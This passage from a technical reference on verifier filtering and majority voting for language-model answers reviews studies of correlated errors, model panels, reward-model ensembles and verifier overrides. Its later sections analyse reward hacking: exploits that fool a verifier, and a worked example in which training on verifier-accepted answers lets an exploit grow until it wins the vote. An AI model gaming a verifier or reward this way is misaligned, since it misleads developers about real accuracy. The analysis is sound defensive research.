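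The earlier examples were a common mistake that the verifier catches and a rare one that it misses. The correct answer wins the vote in both cases if the filter uses a score threshold. If the filter keeps a fixed number of top scorers instead, a rare exploit can still win when the pool is large.

When the generator often makes a mistake that the verifier misses, neither filtering by score nor voting helps. The correct answer wins the vote 15% of the time with ten samples and about 0.3% of the time with 100, so drawing more samples makes failure more likely. Voting can fail even if the verifier catches some of the mistakes. If 50% of the samples share a wrong answer, the vote fails with enough samples when the verifier accepts more than 54% of those wrong samples. Changing the outcome requires new information, such as a verifier that checks the step containing the mistake or a generator that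 makes different mistakes.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the generator's frequent mistakes and the verifier's blind spots are related, at least when the verifier relies on the generator's own judgement. If they were unrelated, they would seldom coincide. Tan and colleagues tested several error detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 50% is chance level.

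| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the model's samples | 82% to 92% | 36% to 54% |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 67% to 85% | 53% to 75% |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 86% to 96% | 75% to 86% |

The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions. The disagreement detector was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because the samples agree. The results for the other two detectors are more informative, since nothing in their design forces them to do worse on repeated errors. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also tends to accept it when asked to check. In the counting problem, for example, a model that fails to subtract the overlap when solving the problem may also fail to check for that step when grading a solution.

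The voting condition has to hold on each problem separately. Averages across problems are especially misleading when the verifier is more likely to accept the leading wrong answer on problems where that answer is more common. Suppose the correct answer again receives votes from 27% of all samples on every problem. On half of the problems, the leading wrong answer makes up 50% of samples and the verifier accepts it 90% of the time. On the other half, it makes up 10% of samples and the verifier accepts it 10% of the time. The wrong answer's average share is 30% and its average acceptance rate is 50%, which multiply to 15%, well below 27%. But on the first half of the problems, the wrong answer receives votes from 45% of all samples, so it wins every large vote.

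## Using different models and different verifiers

When one model keeps making the same mistake, developers usually collect votes from sources that make different mistakes. They can vary the prompt, the model that generates the candidates, or the verifier that filters them.

If several sources supply equal numbers of candidates, an answer's share of the whole pool is the average of its shares in each source. With a filter, the correct answer therefore wins a large vote when

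average of p × a > average of p_w × b_w for every wrong answer w,

where the averages run over the sources. Take the counting problem again, without a filter, and a model that gives the correct answer, 47, in 40% of its samples and 53 in the other 60%. The table shows what happens if a second model supplies half of the votes.

| Second model's answers | Combined share for 47 | For 53 | For 46 | Winner |
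|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% 47, 60% 53 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 53 |
| 40% 47, 60% 46 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 47 |
| 10% 47, 90% 46 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 46 |

In the middle row, the correct answer would lose a vote among any one model's candidates, but it wins when the models' candidates are pooled. The last row shows that adding a source with different mistakes is not enough if that source is too inaccurate.

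### Different prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest option. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tried it in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system took a vote among eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Some attempts used the original prompt, and others used prompts that told the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

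With the original prompt alone, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Two mixtures, which kept the original prompt for five and three of the eight attempts, each solved 40, and an equal mixture of all four prompts solved 38. Each mixture had only one run and the baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, so these results are too weak to establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse. With a prompt that asked for code first, the system solved 41 problems, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test. The results do make a large gain from mixing prompts unlikely.

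Nitarach gives two explanations. The system sampled at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, so attempts with the same prompt already followed different paths. The alternative prompts also seemed weaker, each solving 36 to 39 problems when used for all eight attempts. At a lower temperature, where different prompts should help more, the equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt solved 38.

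The paper also reports that the correlation between attempts at the same problem was negative in all 19 cases measured, and that different prompts therefore had no positive correlation to reduce. The negative values are not evidence for this, because the formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the mixture of right and wrong answers. With eight attempts, the result is always −0.143.

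Replacing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31 problems with the same number of attempts.

### Different generators

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested whether agreement between models can replace a verifier. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates for each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system returned the candidate whose answer matched the most of these three models' answers, and broke ties in favour of the answer that more candidates shared.

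| How the system chose from the 12 candidates | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote among the candidates | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B scored its own candidates | 30.0% | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Best of four trained verifiers on that benchmark | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the panel | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| A perfect choice | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

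The panel matched or beat every trained verifier, although its leads over the best one were small enough to be due to chance. Its 20-point lead over the plain vote on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems out of 30.

Some of this gain may come from adding stronger models rather than from combining different ones. To separate these effects, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples from each of those models. Diversity clearly helped on only one of the three tests. With four votes, the mixed panel was 12.5 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA its advantage ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points across panel sizes.

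Errors also remained strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families. With four votes, the effective number of independent votes is 1.3 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

### Predicting whether a panel will work

Liu derived a formula for the panel's accuracy from its size M, the members' average accuracy p, the average correlation r between their errors, and the share s of wrong answers that match the most common one. It rests on four assumptions:

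1. Problems differ in difficulty. Each has its own chance that a member is right, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean p and a spread that produces the correlation r.
2. Given that chance, members answer independently.
3. A wrong member gives the shared wrong answer with probability s and otherwise an answer that nobody else gives.
4. The panel is right if at least one member is correct and the correct answer has at least as many votes as the shared wrong one.

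The probability that all members agree on the shared wrong answer is then

s^M × ∏ ((1 − p)k + j) / (k + j), with k = 1/r − 1,

where the product runs from j = 0 to M − 1. For three members with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.77, or about 0.15. The panel is unanimously wrong on 1.9% of problems if s = 0.5 and on 10.9% if s = 0.9. With independent errors and s = 0.5, the figure would be 0.3%.

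The same inputs give a panel accuracy of 82% for s = 0.5 and 74% for s = 0.9, compared with 70% for a single member. The panel figures are on the high side because the fourth assumption counts every tie as correct. If the software broke ties at random, panel accuracy would fall to 75% and 72%.

Across seven benchmarks, a version that allows for several common wrong answers predicted the panel's accuracy with an average error of 2.8 points. It overestimated accuracy on the hardest tests, predicting 53% on AIME 2025 when the panel achieved 43%, perhaps partly because of how ties were treated. To choose between a panel and a verifier, a developer can compare the predicted accuracy with the verifier's accuracy on the same labelled problems. Liu suggests that a few hundred problems are enough.

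Even when models from different families agree, their answer may be wrong. Four models answered 26 of the 198 GPQA questions unanimously, and the grader marked six of those answers wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct but formatted differently. On one of the remaining four, a question about a particle accelerator, all the models answered 2,500 revolutions when the reference answer was 3,536, because they made the same modelling assumption.

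### When the best model beats the vote

Voting did less well in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access or other tools. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

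When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of wrong answers that matched the most common one, it overstates agreement, because a question that only one model missed counts as 100%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together.

Manrique and colleagues' result differs from Liu's largely because they compared their panel with its best member, whereas Liu compared the panel mainly with a plain vote among one model's samples. The Colombian vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and nearly 10 percentage points above their average of 74.6%. Liu also found that a panel does not beat its best member when the members differ greatly in strength. In a test on short Python programs, the panel reached 90.9% and its best member 93.3%.

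A vote among models of very unequal accuracy can be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors are independent. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weak models can outvote the strong one. In the Colombian study, accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had one vote. Weighting the votes by the log-odds described earlier would let the 90% model decide every question in the three-model example, but setting the weights requires labelled questions.

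A panel's advantage also depends on the answer format. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so errors often coincide, while a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can end in almost any number. In Liu's tests, the panel's lead over a plain vote was 7.2 points on olympiad problems but only 2.6 and 2.4 on the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro. A panel is therefore most promising when wrong answers can vary widely, its members are similarly accurate, and nobody knows which member is best.

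### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. N-version programming runs several separately written programs on the same input and returns the majority output. Early estimates of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

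In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, so the experiment, like filter-then-vote, included only candidates that had passed a filter. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

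Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 such inputs would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be more likely to survive testing, because testing catches individual slips more easily.

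Voting would still have helped. By the published counts, an average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, while two or more programs in a randomly chosen group of three failed on about 37. Because the programs shared mistakes, that was well above the one or so expected if failures had been independent. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

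*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entry test. Shape of Code compared the joint failures with those expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs | Expected joint failures | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
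| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust the excess over independence was much larger.

### Three verifiers with overlapping blind spots

Verifiers can share mistakes in the same way. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 10% of the exploits a generator produces, and the filter keeps only candidates that all three accept. If their mistakes are independent, the filter accepts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of exploits. If all three accept the same exploits, the filter accepts 10%, and the second and third verifiers add no protection.

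| Overlap between blind spots | All three accept | At least two accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Each verifier shares half of its blind spot with each of the others | 0% | 15% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows that a majority vote among verifiers can be worse than a single verifier. Even a modest overlap matters if all three verifiers share it. If they share one fifth of each blind spot and the rest is independent, the strict filter accepts about 2% of exploits, 20 times the rate under full independence.

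Suppose that on each problem half of the samples share an exploit and 30% are correct, and that each verifier gives the same verdict on every candidate with that exploit. When all three verifiers accept the exploit, it gets votes from half of the samples and the correct answer gets votes from at most 30%, so the correct answer loses. This happens on one problem in 1,000 if the verifiers fail independently, but on one in ten if they fail on the same problems.

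Requiring all three verifiers to accept a candidate also removes some correct ones. If each verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates, the filter keeps about 73% of them when the verifiers' errors are independent, and at least 70% in any case.

### Averaging reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much combining the scores of several reward models protects against exploits. They trained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. They used these to choose among up to 64 summaries of each online post, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons on average. Using the average score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when all five came from the same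 copy and 90% when they came from different copies.

The ensembles failed when all their members favoured the same feature. When the team trained an assistant to score highly, lists rose to about 50% of its answers, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long after similar training. Methods that penalise disagreement cannot detect such cases, because the members agree.

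*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that a developer draws n reward models independently from the same training process and averages their scores. As n grows, the true quality of a model optimised for that average approaches the quality obtained by optimising for the process's mean reward, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging more reward models therefore does not remove any bias in that mean.

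This is because each score consists of the true reward, an error common to all the reward models and an individual error. Suppose the common error overrates an exploit by 0.5 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging 25 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.06 but leaves the common error at 0.5. The theorem concerns training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but the same arithmetic applies when averaged scores are used to select a candidate.

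### Weighting weak verifiers

A plain average also gives poor verifiers as much influence as good ones. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) reported that best-of-N improved as the number of verifiers grew. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) later compared that method with others, all choosing from 100 responses by Llama 3.3 70B. But multi-agent verification averaged 71.6% over four benchmarks, slightly below the 72.2% of a plain vote. Averaging ten leading reward models gave 69.1%. The paper's own method, Weaver, reached 87.7% by weighting 33 reward models and model judges.

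Weaver turns the scores into acceptances and rejections, drops uninformative verifiers and estimates the acceptance rates of the others from how often they agree. It assumes that, once we know whether a response is correct, one verifier's verdict carries no information about another's. If a share p of responses is correct, verifiers i and j then both accept a response with probability

p × a_i × a_j + (1 − p) × b_i × b_j.

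Weaver estimates p from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data. It measures the joint acceptance rate for every pair of verifiers, finds the values of a and b that fit best, and returns the response with the highest estimated probability of being correct.

When verifiers make the same mistakes, the independence assumption fails and they look more accurate than they are. Suppose half of the responses are correct and two verifiers each accept 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. If they err independently, both accept 41% of all responses. If they accept exactly the same wrong responses but still err independently on correct ones, this rises to 45.5%. Fitting the formula to that figure, with equal rates for both verifiers, gives acceptance rates of about 95% for correct responses and 5% for wrong ones, instead of the true 90% and 10%.

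Weaver's large gain shows that weighting can help even when the independence assumption doesn't hold exactly. But the gains became smaller as the team added verifiers, and the team attributes this to correlated biases on hard examples. Weaver also returns the top-scoring response without a vote, so a rare exploit that fools the most trusted verifiers can still win.

### Choosing members by measured overlap

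A model's name or vendor does not reliably predict which mistakes it shares with other models. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu's panel of models from different families had a lower average error correlation than three Qwen models, but the Qwen models' errors were less correlated on three of the five benchmarks.

Overall agreement is also misleading, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. The useful figures are how often two generators give the same wrong answer to the same problem, and how often two verifiers accept the same wrong candidate, particularly on problems where many samples share that candidate's answer.

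Suppose a developer collects 200 exploits and tests three verifiers on them.

| Filter | Exploits accepted | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20 (10%) | – |
| B alone | 20 (10%) | – |
| C alone | 30 (15%) | – |
| A and B | 16 (8%) | 2 |
| A and C | 4 (2%) | 3 |

C is the weakest verifier on its own, but it is a better one to pair with A than B is, provided it accepts enough correct candidates. Multiplying the verifiers' individual rates of accepting exploits would have made B look better. Measuring the overlap requires directly counting the exploits that both verifiers accept, and ruling out a joint acceptance rate as low as 0.1% takes about 3,000 exploits, as calculated earlier.

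Pairwise figures are not enough for three or more members, because each pair of verifiers can share exploits even when no exploit fools all three. The developer should therefore test the complete panel or filter on labelled problems not used to choose the members, and compare it with the best single member given the same computation. The generators should also run separately so they cannot copy each other's cheats.

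## When the verifier and the vote disagree

After filtering and voting, the highest-scoring candidate's answer may differ from the one that won the vote. The highest-scoring answer may be correct but too rare to win, or it may be an exploit that the vote has kept out.

### Two pools with the same votes and scores

In the counting problem, the correct answer is 47, and candidates that don't account for the overlap give 53. Two generators each produce ten candidates that pass the filter.

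| Votes and scores | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes, scores from 0.80 to 0.86 | 53 (wrong) | 47 (correct) |
| Three votes, scores from 0.95 to 0.97 | 47 (correct) | 53 (exploit) |

The top score is right in pool A and the vote is right in pool B, so any rule that uses only votes and scores gets one of them wrong. If 80% of such disagreements are like pool B, following the vote is right 80% of the time, and no other rule of this kind can do better. To learn that percentage, an operator has to check disagreements on problems with known answers.

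*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) proves a related result about systems that answer only the half of their cases in which they are most confident. Such a system could measure confidence by the top score or by the gap between the top two. The paper proves that no calculation on unlabelled scores can determine which measure would give higher accuracy. The proof does not cover methods that read the question or the candidates, so these can still supply evidence that the scores lack.

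Without such evidence, the vote is usually the better default. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) ran debates among three different models on six benchmarks and found that the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where the models disagreed.

### How strong the verifier's evidence must be

Let p_m be the chance that the most common answer is correct, and p_c the chance that a rarer challenger is correct, before anyone sees the verifier's verdict. If the verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, accepting the challenger multiplies its chance relative to the majority answer's by a/b. The challenger is then the better choice when

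a/b > p_m/p_c.

If the challenger is an exploit that the verifier always accepts, b is 1, so acceptance is no evidence in its favour.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma et al., 2026) measured these quantities for small models that answered each problem four times. On GSM8K, answers with three of the four votes were correct 77.8% of the time, and answers with one vote 9.7% of the time. A verifier must therefore have a ratio a/b of about 8 to overturn a 3–1 vote. When the small models checked their own solutions, they accepted 57.0% of the correct ones and 36.5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.6. The much larger gpt-oss-120b accepted 86.7% of the correct solutions and 1.8% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 47.5.

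Agrawal and colleagues set a higher bar of 32.4 for a 3–1 vote. They compare the challenger's odds after the verdict with the majority answer's odds before it, but evidence for the challenger also counts against the majority answer. Their MATH-500 results fit the lower bar better. gpt-oss-120b's ratio there was 11.8, below their bar of 27.9 for 3–1 votes, yet all five of the 3–1 votes it overturned had been wrong. Five cases are too few to settle the matter.

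### What happens when a verifier overrules the vote

In the same experiments, the verifier was used only when the four samples disagreed. It received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. The table gives accuracy on those cases. JEEBench contains problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The structured check required the verifier to quote the facts that each solution relied on and test its conditions, while the free-form check let it reason in any way before choosing.

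| Benchmark (cases) | Vote | Self-check, structured | gpt-oss-120b, structured | gpt-oss-120b, free-form | Correct answer among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (303) | 61.1% | 48.2% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| MATH-500 (601) | 31.6% | 28.0% | 41.3% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| JEEBench (694) | 20.6% | 18.2% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 40.5% |

Across the three benchmarks, the free-form check corrected 264 wrong votes and made six correct ones wrong, while self-checking corrected 79 and made 157 wrong. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to validate, which could favour that model, but its gains were about as large on the unaltered half.

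A verifier can also help on some problems and hurt on others. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a small model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given answer. As a verifier, this model scores each candidate by the probability of its reasoning given its answer. Korman compared it with a vote among 32 samples, using only problems with both correct and wrong samples. One of the two tasks was Countdown, which requires combining four numbers into an expression that equals a target.

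| Task | Correct samples | Problems | Vote | Verifier's top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Minority | 1,387 | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown | Majority | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | Minority | 141 | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K | Majority | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, compared with the vote, the verifier gained about 27 problems where correct samples were the minority and lost about 23 where they were the majority, so overall accuracy hardly changed (75.4% for the vote and 76.5% for the verifier). An operator could keep the gains and avoid the losses only by telling the two groups apart, which requires knowing the answers. The Countdown result is less useful because software can check those answers exactly by evaluating the expression.

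### Close votes

One compromise is to let the verifier intervene only when the vote is close. Shu (2026) studied a version of this in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, where a second model solves the problem and its answer replaces one of seven votes. The replacement takes at most one vote from the leading answer and gives at most one to a rival, so the lead shrinks by at most two. A lead of three or more therefore always survives, regardless of how accurate the second model is or how correlated the votes are.

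Shu tested this on 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems, with three separate votes on each. GPT-4o-mini supplied the seven samples for each vote, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the replacement. The lead was two or less in 158 of the 570 votes. Using the replacement in those cases raised their accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, or about four points across all 570. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much stronger, with 86% accuracy compared with 64% for single GPT-4o-mini samples. When the models swapped roles, accuracy on close votes fell by 0.9 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

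A second analysis explains why overall accuracy is not enough. Here Shu marked each vote as right or wrong and replaced a randomly chosen mark with the verifier's. If three of the seven votes are right, the result improves when the replaced vote was wrong (a 4/7 chance) and the verifier is right. If four are right, the result gets worse when the replaced vote was right (also 4/7) and the verifier is wrong. The change in accuracy on these close votes is therefore

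(4/7) × [P₃ × v₃ − P₄ × (1 − v₄)],

where P₃ and P₄ are the shares of close votes with three and four right, and v₃ and v₄ are the verifier's accuracies on them. In a small programming test, a verifier that was right 87% of the time overall was right on only five of the 14 close votes, and accuracy on those votes fell by 24.5 points. Nobody could deploy this version, because marking the votes requires the correct answers, but it shows that a verifier has to be tested on close votes specifically.

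In a different setting, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster-response workflows from 26 software tools. GPT-4o then read the three most common workflows and the tools' specifications, without the vote counts, and could replace the winner however large its lead. It corrected 90 wrong winners but replaced 175 correct ones with wrong ones. Restricting the verifier to close votes brought no reliable gain.

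| Lead, as a share of all votes | Correct votes | Broken by the verifier | Wrong votes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 51 | 22 (43%) | 21 |
| 10% to 20% | 39 | 9 (23%) | 16 |
| 20% to 30% | 60 | 18 (30%) | 15 |
| 30% to 50% | 94 | 28 (30%) | 20 |
| 50% or more | 394 | 98 (25%) | 18 |

Most of the correct votes that the verifier changed to wrong answers had large leads, because most correct votes had large leads. It changed correct votes to wrong answers at an even higher rate when the lead was smallest. Chen and colleagues also used some runs to choose a maximum lead at which the verifier could override the vote, then tested that limit on other runs. With the limit, the verifier corrected 38 wrong votes and changed 39 correct ones to wrong answers.

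The condition a/b > p_m/p_c helps to reconcile the two studies. A close vote brings p_m/p_c near 1, so a smaller a/b is enough, but the verifier must still meet the condition on those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was as accurate on close votes as on the rest. GPT-4o's choices were much weaker evidence. When the vote was wrong and the correct workflow was among the three, GPT-4o found it 50% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice. It also seems to have favoured longer workflows, since 53% of its harmful changes added steps but only 28% of its corrections did. Shu's weaker verifier also gained nothing on close votes, which fits this explanation. However, Shu's verifiers solved mathematics problems themselves while GPT-4o chose among finished plans, so the difference in results may not be due to verifier strength alone.

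### Selecting an answer or solving the problem again

A strong verifier may beat the vote simply because it is better than the generator at solving the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests this by rerunning the verifier without showing it the candidates. Qwen3.5-27B answered each multiple-choice question about a video eight times, and a second model, the verifier, viewed frames from the video and picked an answer.

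| Benchmark and verifier | Vote | Verifier with candidates | Verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | About 88% |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 62.0% | 54.1% |
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9% | 51.8% | 32.5% |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 87.8% | About 84% |

On TempCompass, Muse beat the vote by eight points but did slightly better without the candidates, so the operator could skip the eight samples and ask Muse directly. Phi-3.5-Vision gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still lost to the vote. Of the four pairings in the table, only GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes beat both the vote and its own unaided accuracy. But some of its correct picks were answers no candidate had given. Counting those as wrong cuts its lead over the vote from 3.1 to 1.8 points, and the lead is then no longer statistically reliable after correction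 for multiple tests.

The experiments with gpt-oss-120b lack this control. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how often the model solves the unaltered problems by itself, so part of its large gain may come from solving the problems rather than selecting among candidates.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared combinations of three reasoning models with each model alone on 150 competition mathematics problems. In each combination, one model supplied 16 votes, and a second could overturn the result if enough of its eight answers agreed on a different one. When the second model was stronger, it corrected many of the first model's errors, but no combination was reliably better than the stronger model alone, even when that model had only eight votes.

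### Choosing between the vote, a second check and a person

Agreement among samples justifies accepting the vote only to the extent that similar agreement has proved correct on labelled problems. With larger models on GSM8K, Agrawal and colleagues found that one of 1,082 unanimous answers was wrong. With small models on JEEBench, 36 of 78 (46.2%) were wrong. Their system returned these answers unchecked because it called the verifier only when samples disagreed.

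**Overruling the vote.** An operator should let the verifier overrule the vote only if, on labelled problems of the same kind, it corrects wrong votes more often than it replaces right ones with wrong answers. If these two outcomes were equally likely, six corrections and no errors would still occur about 1.6% of the time, so a few corrections are weak evidence for a rule that will run on thousands of problems. The verifier's rate of agreement with the vote is a poor substitute for labels. *ALIVE* (2026) proves that a source's rate of disagreement with the majority can differ from its error rate by up to the share of cases in which the majority is wrong.

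In Ma and Zhang's study, when the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time, so a verifier that can only choose among the candidates cannot correct the other 57%. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. It worked better to check the answer with an independent method, by having the model write eight programs to compute it. The system overruled the vote only if at least six programs agreed on a different answer, which corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. When all eight had to agree, the system changed the vote on only eight distinct problems.

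**Abstaining.** A system that may decline to answer should be measured on both its coverage (the share of problems it answers) and its error rate on those problems. Evidence too weak to overturn a vote can still help decide when to abstain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and withhold the 20% they were least certain of. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's error rate on the remaining answers was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when average token probability was used to rank the answers instead. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the improvement was smaller, and two other models got worse.

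**Sending the problem to a person.** *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that when a system passes a case on, what matters is the output of the whole system, including whoever decides next. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, c the cost of a review, h the reviewer's accuracy and p the chance that the system's answer is right. Returning the answer is cheaper when

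(1 − p) × L < c + (1 − h) × L.

With L = 100, c = 5 and h = 95%, a review costs 10 on average, so the system should return an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Applied to the votes among four samples in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, this gives:

| Problems and models | Votes for the answer | Correct | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, larger models | 4 of 4 | 99.9% | Return it |
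| MATH-500, small models | 4 of 4 | 96.0% | Return it |
| GSM8K, small models | 3 of 4 | 77.8% | Send it to a person |
| JEEBench, small models | 4 of 4 | 53.8% | Send it to a person |

The operator has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the reviewer receives, which are likely to be harder than average. The operator should also send a random sample of unanimous answers for review. A reviewer who saw only disagreements on JEEBench would have missed the 36 unanimous errors.

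## Training on answers chosen by filter and vote

Filter-then-vote protects a fixed generator against an exploit that is too rare to win the vote. But developers often train the generator on the answers the system selects, then sample from the new version. If the verifier accepts an exploit more often than it accepts correct answers, each round of training can make the exploit more common, until it wins the vote.

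### How training multiplies a rare exploit

The following calculation is original to this reference. It uses the running example and makes the idealised assumption that, after each round, the generator produces each kind of candidate in the same proportion as in the set just selected. The verifier never changes, and all exploits give the same answer.

Suppose the developer trains on everything the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 100% of exploits, so each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct candidates by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After t rounds, the ratio is

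(0.005/0.30) × (1/0.9)^t.

The ratio starts at 1 to 60 and reaches parity after 39 rounds.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Exploits | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 1 | 78% | 1.5% | 74% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 91% |
| 39 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 95% |
| 60 | 10% | 90% | 99% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the ordinary errors, but it peaks after four rounds and then falls. The acceptance rate never stops rising, so a developer who watched only that figure would see what looks like steady progress. With large pools, the vote also hides the problem, because it returns the correct answer until the exploit first gets more votes, after 38 rounds.

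The speed depends on how often the verifier rejects correct candidates. Parity would take 408 rounds if it accepted 99% of them, but only nine if it accepted 60%. If it accepted all of them, the ratio would not change under this rule.

Training on best-of-100 winners is far more dangerous. A pool of 100 contains an exploit 39% of the time, and the exploit is then selected, so exploits make up 39% of the next generator's samples. After a second round, almost all samples are exploits.

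A third option is to train only on accepted candidates that agree with the filtered vote. In a pool of 1,000, the correct answer beats the exploit by about 270 votes to five, so the training set contains no exploits and one round of training removes them from the generator's output. But if half of the samples share an exploit that the verifier always accepts, the exploit wins the vote and the training set contains nothing else. The next generator then never gives the correct answer, so no later vote can recover it.

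### Why the starting error rate can mislead

Developers often train with reinforcement learning, using the verifier's score as the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors. Let J be the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero if J is positive, grows towards one if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. In experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors, the direction of change also switched at J = 0.

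The verifier in the running example starts with a high J of 0.79, because it accepts 90% of correct candidates and 11% of wrong ones. Training then removes the wrong candidates that the verifier catches and leaves those it misses, so J falls. Under the idealised rule, J is 0.74 after one round, 0.42 after two, 0.01 after three and −0.09 after four, when accuracy starts to fall. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift, and their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

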